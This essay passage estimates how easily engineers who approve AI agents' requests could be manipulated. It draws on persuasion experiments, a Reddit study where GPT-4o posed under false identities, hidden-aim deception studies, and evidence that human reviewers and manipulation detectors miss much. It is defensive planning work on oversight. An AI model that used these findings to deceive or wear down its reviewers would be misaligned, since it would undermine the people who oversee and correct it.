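If L is large enough, the formula can be used to justify almost any safeguard. With C = 2, S = 40 and r = 0.5, an L of one billion lowers the break-even probability to about 1 in 12 million. Anyone who wants a particular safeguard can then justify it by describing a worse catastrophe. Philosophers discuss an extreme version as "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

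Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which he thinks deserves very serious attention. He also notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. A planner may similarly choose to spend somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. Sunstein thinks a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion harm makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. That exception leaves the problem unsolved, because the people who cite such odds are usually talking about catastrophes.

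Two checks remove much of the difficulty. The first is to ask whether the safeguard would work in the scenario that makes L so large. An AI system capable of causing a billion units of damage could probably persuade a second engineer as well, so r might be one in ten million rather than one half. Then rL is only 100, and the break-even probability rises to 30%. The second check is to look for equally remote catastrophes that the safeguard could cause. If shutting people out of decisions has a small chance of excluding the one person who would have prevented a disaster, S grows along with L and the break-even probability stays well above zero.

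Neither check settles a case in which the loss is vast, the safeguard works and the side harm is small. Some people would follow the formula there, and others would refuse to let a probability that nobody can estimate decide. This problem seldom arises from p, because the chance that an engineer will approve something they shouldn't is higher than one in a million. The very small probabilities mostly concern what an AI system would attempt and how much damage would follow, so they enter the formula through L.

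### Deciding without a probability

Planners who say they can't put a number on p can use minimax regret, which doesn't need one. For each option, the planner works out the maximum regret, which is the most they could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option where it is smallest. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of rL − C, and installing the safeguard has a maximum regret of C + S. In the example with a side harm of 40, these are 48 and 42, so a planner following the rule would install the safeguard.

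With two options and two possible states of the world, this means installing the safeguard whenever its break-even probability is below 50%. The rule gives the same answer as assuming that p is one half. That is a strong assumption, and the method is meant to avoid making any. If p were 5%, the recommended safeguard would raise the expected loss from 5 to 42.5.

An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the team could remove its existing checks and rely entirely on its engineers, which would gain 10 if they were robust and lose 150 if they were easy to manipulate. That option has a maximum regret of 98, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the safeguard's maximum regret from 42 to 52, because the team could have gained 10 if the engineers were robust. The maximum regret of doing nothing stays at 48, so the rule now recommends doing nothing, even though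 the team has learned nothing new about the engineers or the safeguard.

Minimax regret is most useful when the planner has no idea what p is and the two losses are very unequal. More often, planners can give a range even if they can't name a single figure. A planner who is confident that p is between 5% and 30% should install the safeguard with no side harm, since it breaks even at 4%, and reject the one with a side harm of 40, since it breaks even at 47%. Only the safeguard in the middle row, which breaks even at 11%, requires a better estimate of how easily these people are manipulated.

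## Estimating manipulability from controlled experiments

To find out how easily an AI system could manipulate a group of people, a planner would ideally let it try on half of them and leave the other half alone. Experiments on AI persuasion have roughly this design, and together include more than 100,000 participants. But most of them measured how much a stranger's opinion changed during an open argument about policy, so the planner still has to work out what the results imply about, for example, whether an engineer would agree to a request to delete backups.

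### AI systems against expert persuaders

The four experiments that Clark summarised are the hardest test so far. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which used text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, which shows how much ratings change without any attempt to persuade.

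The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 online workers in a four-round tournament. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

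| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they used 54% more factual claims per conversation but gained only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Their gap to the AI went from 6.0 points to 4.1 if one compares them each time with the AI conversations from the same experiment. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI conversations from all three.)

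Most planners need to know how far the AI shifted people's ratings compared with the control group, which was about 12.9 points, rather than how far it outperformed human persuaders. Its lead over humans is useful to an organisation that already knows how often human con artists succeed against its staff and wants to know how much worse an AI might be. Without such a record, a planner who hears that AI "beats world champions" learns little about how easily the audience is persuaded. The 12.9-point shift was also measured straight after the conversation, and most of it had disappeared when the researchers asked again months later.

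### Volume of information

When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds.

The slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. A company that capped the length and speed of its agent's messages might remove about 30% of the effect if its engineers responded as these participants did.

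Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation among 13 averages. The researchers can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or whether a long list looks like a strong case.

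An earlier British study in *Science* gives better causal evidence because it randomised the AI's instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than the plain instruction did.

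In the British study, giving the model information about the person increased its persuasive effect by less than half a percentage point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the British study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

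Training made a larger difference than tailoring. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A planner therefore can't assume that only an AI company's best model would be persuasive. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

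Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concludes that AI persuades less by psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims. But those claims can be false. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, participants who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Even if it looks like argument, overwhelming someone with false claims is manipulation when the AI knows they are false or doesn't care.

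Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is only weak evidence that lying doesn't help a model persuade people.

### Donations and votes

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

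Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the donations were fractions of a pound and may be weak evidence about real decisions to donate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also call the donation low-stakes. The objection is a good reason not to use 21.3p to predict anything larger. It weakens the comparison with the canvassers less, because they were asking for the same small sums.

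A more serious difficulty for a planner is that much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from getting donors to give more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI. An engineer asked to approve a deletion either approves it or refuses, so the 6.0-point difference is the better guide to decisions of that kind.

The donation result also doesn't show that a shift in opinion predicts what people will do. The same researchers cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. The policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues showed a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour.

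In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The samples came to more than 5,800 people in the three countries, plus 500 who discussed a local ballot measure in the US, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary republished by e-mc2.gr. The conversations changed preferences between the candidates more than traditional video advertisements typically do, though participants were still answering a survey, where the stakes are lower than in an election.

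These participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Their opinions moved anyway, so telling people that an AI has an agenda is unlikely to be enough protection. A specific reason for distrust may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased.

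### Deception for money

A quiz experiment comes closer to the planner's problem, because the persuader sometimes lied and people could lose a reward by believing the lie. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a person who earned a bonus for success. On about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

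People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got 30% of the questions wrong, so the 46% figure does not measure manipulability. Compared with that group, Claude's deception reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points and human deception reduced it by 8.

Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12 points, slightly less than its lies lowered it, but participants had less room to improve than to get worse. The lies spoiled about a fifth of the answers that participants would otherwise have got right, and the honest arguments fixed about two-fifths of those they would have got wrong. (Both figures ignore answers that moved the opposite way.) Participants could therefore partly tell good advice from bad, and a planner who assumed that they would believe anything would be wrong.

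Participants also learned to be warier of Claude. Its success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while human persuaders' success stayed level. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement with Claude fell from 73% to 60%. But half of Claude's advice was bad, so they had far more chances to catch it than they would with an adviser that is nearly always right.

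In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a smaller lead over humans. It persuaded people of the wrong answer 35% of the time, compared with 28% for human persuaders on the same types of question, and it had no significant lead overall. The reason for the AI systems' advantage is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to confident words such as "completely" and "totally", but the AI systems in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

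### Hidden aims

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used their PUPPET framework to study manipulation in everyday advice. GPT-4o talked with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States about questions such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations it had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent on it, or helpful, such as encouraging them to spend less. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

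Across all the conversations, beliefs moved by an average of 3.3 points. The median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so the typical person's belief hardly changed, while some people's beliefs moved a long way in either direction. The people with large changes matter most when a plan fails as soon as one person yields.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score the conversations using four published methods for spotting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A company that searches its agent's messages for manipulative tactics may therefore learn little about whether the agent is changing anyone's mind. These weak correlations don't prove the tactics are ineffective, since poor detectors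 would produce the same result.

Other evidence suggests that the AI's objective may matter more than its technique. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI systems with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Systems with only a hidden objective did nearly as well as those that also had explicit psychological strategies.

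### Results from older models

Until about the middle of 2025, "AI is no more persuasive than people" was a reasonable summary of the evidence, and planners will still come across the claim. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour.

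Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, reached a similar result from seven studies and 17,422 participants. On average, language models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of their 12 estimates measured the effect of a single written message rather than a conversation. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average doesn't describe any one model or setting well.

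Parity is less reassuring than it sounds, because human fraudsters do a great deal of damage and an AI that only matched them could talk to far more people at once.

### What the participants had to lose

In most of these experiments, participants risked little by changing their minds, since nobody would blame them for agreeing with a housing policy. They had no training in resisting the persuader, no log to check and no colleague to ask, and they were paid to have the conversation. An overseer's situation may differ in these ways, which could make the overseer harder to manipulate than the results suggest. Expertise probably also helps people resist persuasion, though perhaps not by much. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

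Other features of the experiments could make overseers seem harder to manipulate than they are. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics to protect participants, and no ethics board would let an AI blackmail someone or forge a message from their manager. The persuaders were also strangers with a few minutes to make their case, whereas an engineer may have worked with the same agent for months and found it reliable. Linch reports that practitioners find it hard to draw out an AI's full persuasive ability in a laboratory, for practical and ethical reasons.

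These biases push in opposite directions and nobody has measured their sizes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The experiments do rule out some extreme assumptions. It is hard to claim that ordinary people simply ignore AI arguments given a shift of nearly 13 points, or that people are helpless given that most quiz takers still chose the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one.

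### From an average shift to a probability

Suppose a planner has to use the 12.9-point average shift to estimate how often an engineer would approve the deletion of backups. The planner can learn very little from the average alone. Suppose every engineer would have to move 50 points on some scale of willingness before approving. The same average could come from all of them moving 12.9 points, in which case none approves, or from about 26% (12.9/50) moving exactly 50 points and approving while the rest don't move at all.

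To narrow this down, the planner has to assume something about how people differ. A common choice is a bell curve. Suppose that engineers' willingness to approve has a standard deviation of 25 points, and that 1% of them would approve the request even if the agent made no effort to persuade them. (Both figures are invented.) The calculation then has three steps:

1. On a bell curve, the top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so that is the bar for approval.
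2. A shift of 12.9 points is 12.9/25, or about 0.52 standard deviations, which brings the average engineer that much closer to the bar.
3. The bar is now 1.81 standard deviations above the average, and about 3.5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The result depends heavily on how many people would have approved anyway:

| Would approve without persuasion | Would approve after a 12.9-point shift | Increase (percentage points) |
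|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 22% | 12 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 |

Results about opinions transfer badly to guarded decisions, partly because people start from different positions. Many people in a policy experiment start near the middle, where a modest push changes which side they are on. Engineers should start far from approving a disastrous request.

The planner also has to allow for the differences between a policy chat and an approval request. If caution and training cut the shift to a quarter of its measured size, 1.4% of engineers would approve. If deception and established trust doubled it, about 10% would. The planner's range for this act is roughly 1% to 10%, and every input except the 12.9 is a guess.

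The quiz offers a partial check, because it measured choices directly. Claude's deception raised the share of wrong answers from 30% to 45%, which on a bell curve is a shift of 0.40 standard deviations. The same shift would raise approvals from 1% to 2.7%, close to the 3.5% above. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations assume the same bell curve and the same 1%. Both also depend on the far end of that curve, so they will be too low if a few engineers are far more gullible than the rest.

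A range of 1% to 10% for approvals neither confirms nor rules out the earlier example claim that engineers will refuse at least 95% of the time. If the planner counts engineers as easy to manipulate when more than 5% of them would approve, then p in the break-even formula is the chance that the true rate is above 5%. Given this range, the planner could reasonably put p at 20% or 40%. Both figures are high enough to justify the safeguards that broke even at 4% and 11%, but too low to justify the one that broke even at 47%.

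A planner who needs a firmer estimate would learn more from a small drill than from another large study of policy opinions. Suppose 59 randomly chosen engineers each face a realistic attempt by an AI system to get the backups deleted, and all of them refuse. If at least 5% of engineers would approve the deletion, the chance of all 59 refusing would be less than 5%.

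## Adjusting the estimate for life outside the laboratory

Participants in a persuasion experiment have agreed to read what the AI writes. Outside the laboratory, most people ignore messages from strangers, and many of those who read them have already made up their minds. Writers on AI persuasion disagree about how far this should lower the estimates from experiments. The right adjustment depends on whose manipulability the planner is estimating, because a voter can delete a text unread, whereas an engineer who approves an agent's requests has to look at them.

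In October 2026, Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, judged that AI systems were somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat, at persuasion. Linch accepts that AI has beaten experts in experiments, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside them.

A planner can roughly translate this judgement into an approval rate. If an AI at work moved people only as much as the random laypeople or the canvassers did in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the bell-curve calculation would put the share of engineers approving the deletion at about 1.6% to 2% instead of 3.5%. That discount is probably too large for the engineers, because Linch's low rating partly reflects how few people AI persuasion reaches, and an agent that needs an engineer's approval already has the engineer's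 attention.

### The price of an audience

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. The election experiments fit this last claim. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. One likely reason is that Americans had held their opinions of Trump for years.

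Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put a price on attention. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, they found that chatbots running on Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
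|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points a month later, as it did in the first survey experiment, so that persuading one person takes 20 conversations. Chen and colleagues estimate that video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. (Simon, citing the journal version, gives $48 to $75 for chatbots.)

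The chatbots' cost advantage depends almost entirely on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The $100 figure for videos uses the lowest answer, while the chatbot figures assume that all of the effect survives. With the median answer, a video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530.

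Using 14% for both chatbots and advertisements probably understates how well chatbots work, since a person who replies to a chatbot is paying some attention, while an unskippable advertisement can play with nobody watching. But the two Meta rows count anyone who typed a single statement, whereas the median participant in the experiments took four turns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate how well chatbots work. These figures are too uncertain to support a claim that AI persuades voters at half the usual cost.

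There is stronger evidence that a large audience is hard to find. The advertisement offering $1 was seen by 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote to the chatbot at least twice. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, or roughly four for every 10,000 people.

Campaigns had similar trouble in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, whose campaign sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%. Vendors report higher figures. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at the firm Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Yet the firm's totals, 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations,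 come to about one conversation per 100 texts, possibly because it texted many people more than once.

Suppose Parsi's 400 conversations worked as well as those in the American election experiment. David Rand, a senior author of that research, told reporters that about one in 25 participants switched their voting intention and that about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. At those rates, 16 people would have switched and about five would still have been persuaded a month later. Nobody could detect an effect that small in an election result, even though the laboratory finding would have carried over fully to everyone who replied.

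The loss of effect over a month matters much less when the target is an engineer who can approve deleting the backups, because the approval takes effect at once and later regret does not reverse it.

### The search for effects in the world

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion after the American midterm elections in November 2026 and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, so if the advertisements worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did better than the polls predicted in key races, by about four points.

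Tadepalli also considers foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion on "easy mode", because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

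The election is weak evidence about conversations. Most of the money went on advertisements, which can't respond to voters. Many other things also influence a national election, so advertisements could have won Republicans half a point while something else cost them five. The influence operations are better evidence, because their operators were trying hard and had no scruples. But OpenAI could report only the operations it found, and the first report dates from 2024, when models were less capable.

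AI persuasion may also be rare because few people have seriously tried it. A consultant told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". Convos, which supplies texting chatbots, helped with ten campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July, according to KERA News. With so little use, AI would have had little effect so far even if it were very persuasive.

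Tadepalli limits the search to politics and social media, where strangers send people unsolicited messages. The findings are therefore weak evidence about an assistant that someone consults every day, and even weaker evidence about the politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, who couldn't escape the AI's influence by ignoring a chatbot.

### The Reddit experiment

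The best-known evidence that laboratory figures could be too low comes from an experiment whose subjects didn't know about it. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o take part anonymously in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. According to Linch, the AI's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds.

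OpenAI had tested the same model by asking contractors to rate its written arguments against ones from the forum, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that experiments fail to bring out all of a model's persuasive ability. The Reddit accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since an AI trying to do serious harm wouldn't follow research ethics either.

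The people on the forum never agreed to be subjects. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash, so the 98th-percentile figure comes from unpublished, unreviewed work. The figure is also a ranking, so it doesn't show how often the AI succeeded. A user could outperform 98% of the forum and still fail to change most people's minds.

The gap between the two percentiles may have little to do with hidden ability, because they may simply measure different things. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's test because it measured how persuasive raters found an argument, which is rarely a good guide to how many minds it changes. The forum also shares the laboratory's main advantage, since its members had asked to hear opposing arguments. But unlike most experiments, it included rival arguments from other people and an AI free to lie about itself. The AI apparently did well under both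 conditions, so a planner shouldn't assume that every step away from the laboratory makes people harder to persuade.

### Cases with a known outcome

Successful manipulation can be hard to find. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that nobody audits conversations with chatbots and that watchdogs can't see them. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) says that readers won't notice any difference between the fundraising appeals a campaign's staff write and those that AI writes well. A fake account that wins people over also looks like an ordinary user, which makes it harder to notice than one that fails.

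The attack on the open-source maintainer is valuable partly because it avoids this problem. AISI, which reported the attack in August 2026, was running the agent and could have examined the attempt even if it had succeeded.

The maintainer's refusal is good news, but it should hardly change an estimate. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 40% chance that maintainers would yield to one such attempt in ten, and a 60% chance that they would yield to only one in fifty. Even in the first case, maintainers would refuse 90% of the time, so one refusal lowers the 40% to about 38%.

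Other cases involve people who sought out the conversation. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on one of them before he killed himself. Adults can be drawn in too, as Blake Lemoine was by Google's LaMDA. In a much milder case, which Vector Political's partner described to CBS News, a woman texted a campaign's chatbot for 30 to 45 minutes and then told it something she said she had never told anyone.

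These accounts come from a plaintiff, a man describing his own beliefs, and a company selling its product. They don't show how often such things happen among the many millions of chatbot users, but they do show that attention isn't always scarce. A person who returns to a chatbot every evening spends far more time with it than participants have in any experiment, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

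### How much silence should lower an estimate

Suppose a company has used AI agents for a year and has no record of one manipulating an engineer. This should make the company more confident in its engineers, but how much more depends on how likely anyone was to notice manipulation.

Let p be the probability that the engineers are easy to manipulate, and let q be the chance of seeing no successful manipulation if they are. Assume that if they are robust, there would be none to see. By Bayes' rule, a year of silence changes p to

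pq / (pq + 1 − p).

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose p is 40%. If the engineers are easy to manipulate and the agents tried to manipulate them, three attempts would have succeeded. The company has a 10% chance of noticing each success, so the chance of missing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The new estimate is 0.4 × 0.73 / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6), or about 33%, so a year with no noticed incidents lowers the estimate by only seven percentage points.

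Better detection makes silence much more informative, but only if the agents tried:

| Chance of noticing each success | New estimate if the agents certainly tried | New estimate if there is a 25% chance that they tried |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 38% |
| 50% | 8% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.07% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, even excellent monitoring barely helps, because the most likely reason no incidents were noticed is that no agent tried anything. The safeguard that broke even at 11% would stop being worthwhile only if the company were sure that the agents had tried and that it had at least a 43% chance of noticing each success. A planner who wants to drop a safeguard because "it has never happened here" should have to show evidence of both.

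Failed attempts can supply some of that evidence. If agents had spent all year trying to manipulate engineers who were hard to manipulate, a few of those engineers would probably have complained. A company with no record of successes or refusals probably has agents that weren't trying, or staff who don't report such attempts. Twenty recorded refusals and no known successes would be much more reassuring, provided the company also checked whether manipulation had secured any of the approvals it granted.

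The same reasoning applies to Tadepalli's search. If AI could cheaply swing a national election by ten points, somebody would almost certainly have noticed by now. The lack of any visible effect is therefore strong evidence against an effect that large, but almost no evidence against one as small as five voters in West Virginia. Tadepalli's conclusion that persuasion in studies doesn't translate to the real world is too strong, because much of it could have translated without anyone being able to tell.

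### Different ranges for voters and engineers

For voters who receive unsolicited texts from a chatbot, the field evidence should lower the estimate a great deal. A cautious calculation multiplies Parsi's 1.7% response rate by the one in 25 Americans who switched and by the third of the effect that remained after a month, which gives about 0.02% of the people texted. A generous calculation uses the vendor's 10% response rate and the roughly one in ten participants who switched in Canada and Poland, and assumes that half of the effect lasts, as it did in Britain. That gives 0.5%.

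A campaign that texted a million voters would therefore change between about 200 and 5,000 votes. The estimate by Chen and colleagues, four in 10,000, falls inside this range. The range assumes that people vote as they say they will, and Rand warned that they may not. It doesn't apply to people who discuss politics with an assistant they already use and trust, because they already pay attention to it.

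The field evidence changes the estimate much less for the engineers. They have to read the agent's requests, and they know that an AI wrote them. It isn't clear whether that knowledge protects them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. The topics included whether morning or evening exercise is better, which few people feel strongly about. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI.

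The earlier estimate that 1% to 10% of engineers would approve the deletion can therefore stay the same. Linch's judgement, converted into an approval rate, falls near the lower end of that range. The probability that more than 5% would approve was estimated at 20% to 40%. A quiet year in which agents probably tried nothing would lower the 20% to about 16%, but the 40% should remain because nobody has measured how much an engineer's trust in an agent grows over months of good work. At a probability of about 15% to 40%, the safeguards that break even at 4% and 11% are still justified, but the one that breaks even at 47% is not.

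Planners can often tell when an estimate relies on only one kind of evidence. An estimate based only on experiments usually includes a shift in opinion but not how many people will read the message. People who rely on the lack of incidents rarely say how many attempts there were or who would have noticed a success. An estimate based on one shocking case leaves out the total number of attempts. Giving the same answer for voters and engineers is also a bad sign, because someone who has read only the experiments will tend to think both are easy to manipulate, while someone who has looked only at elections will tend to think neither is.

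## What it costs to assume people are hard to manipulate

A planner who overrates people's resistance to manipulation sees no harm at first. The plan takes little effort and work moves quickly, and the harm comes only when an AI system exploits a decision that everyone thought was safe. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the Harvard researcher Steven Randazzo heard pharmaceutical executives reason this way about language models: "we have humans in the loop, so what's the big deal?" How well those humans protect against manipulation depends on how much of it they catch.

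### Approval points that nobody defends

Suppose a company pairs an automated check with a human reviewer and assumes the reviewer will stop 95% of what the check misses. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so the company would have expected about six to get past both, but 110 did. Its estimate would have been too low by a factor of nearly 20, and every later decision that relied on it, such as whether to keep an offline copy of the backups, would have been based on the same error.

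A company that thinks approvals work also has no reason to protect the people who give them. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is a good reason to ration prompts. Users also remove the approval step themselves. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A plan written a year earlier may still count those sessions as supervised.

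Reviewers' manipulability starts to matter once they have time to read, because their approval then provides protection that a persuasive agent can remove. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats human oversight as a target that attackers will go after in its own right.

### Why experience doesn't correct the assumption

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accepted and rejected outputs can't show whether reviewers read carefully or rubber-stamped. A company could see a 97% approval rate because its agents nearly always made sensible requests or because its engineers had stopped reading them.

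*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in a Los Angeles court in which the defendant never responded and the creditor asked to win by default. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The court had eventually granted all 92 requests the researchers sampled, which does not by itself indicate a problem. Law students then re-examined these and 96 other granted cases, with at least three readings per case at about 14 minutes each. In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment altogether. These were honest mistakes made under time pressure, and nobody would have counted them without the audit.

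Reviewers are unlikely to report that they are being misled. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) cites evidence that experts systematically overestimate their ability to catch errors as they happen. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An agent could therefore mislead them with just a sensible plan and some passing tests.

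Better agents can make the problem worse. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research on automation, which found that people check a system less as its failures become rarer. The company's reviewers are therefore paying least attention when its record looks best. The company can't yet rely on outside research instead, because studies of human oversight mostly use artificial tasks or are purely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

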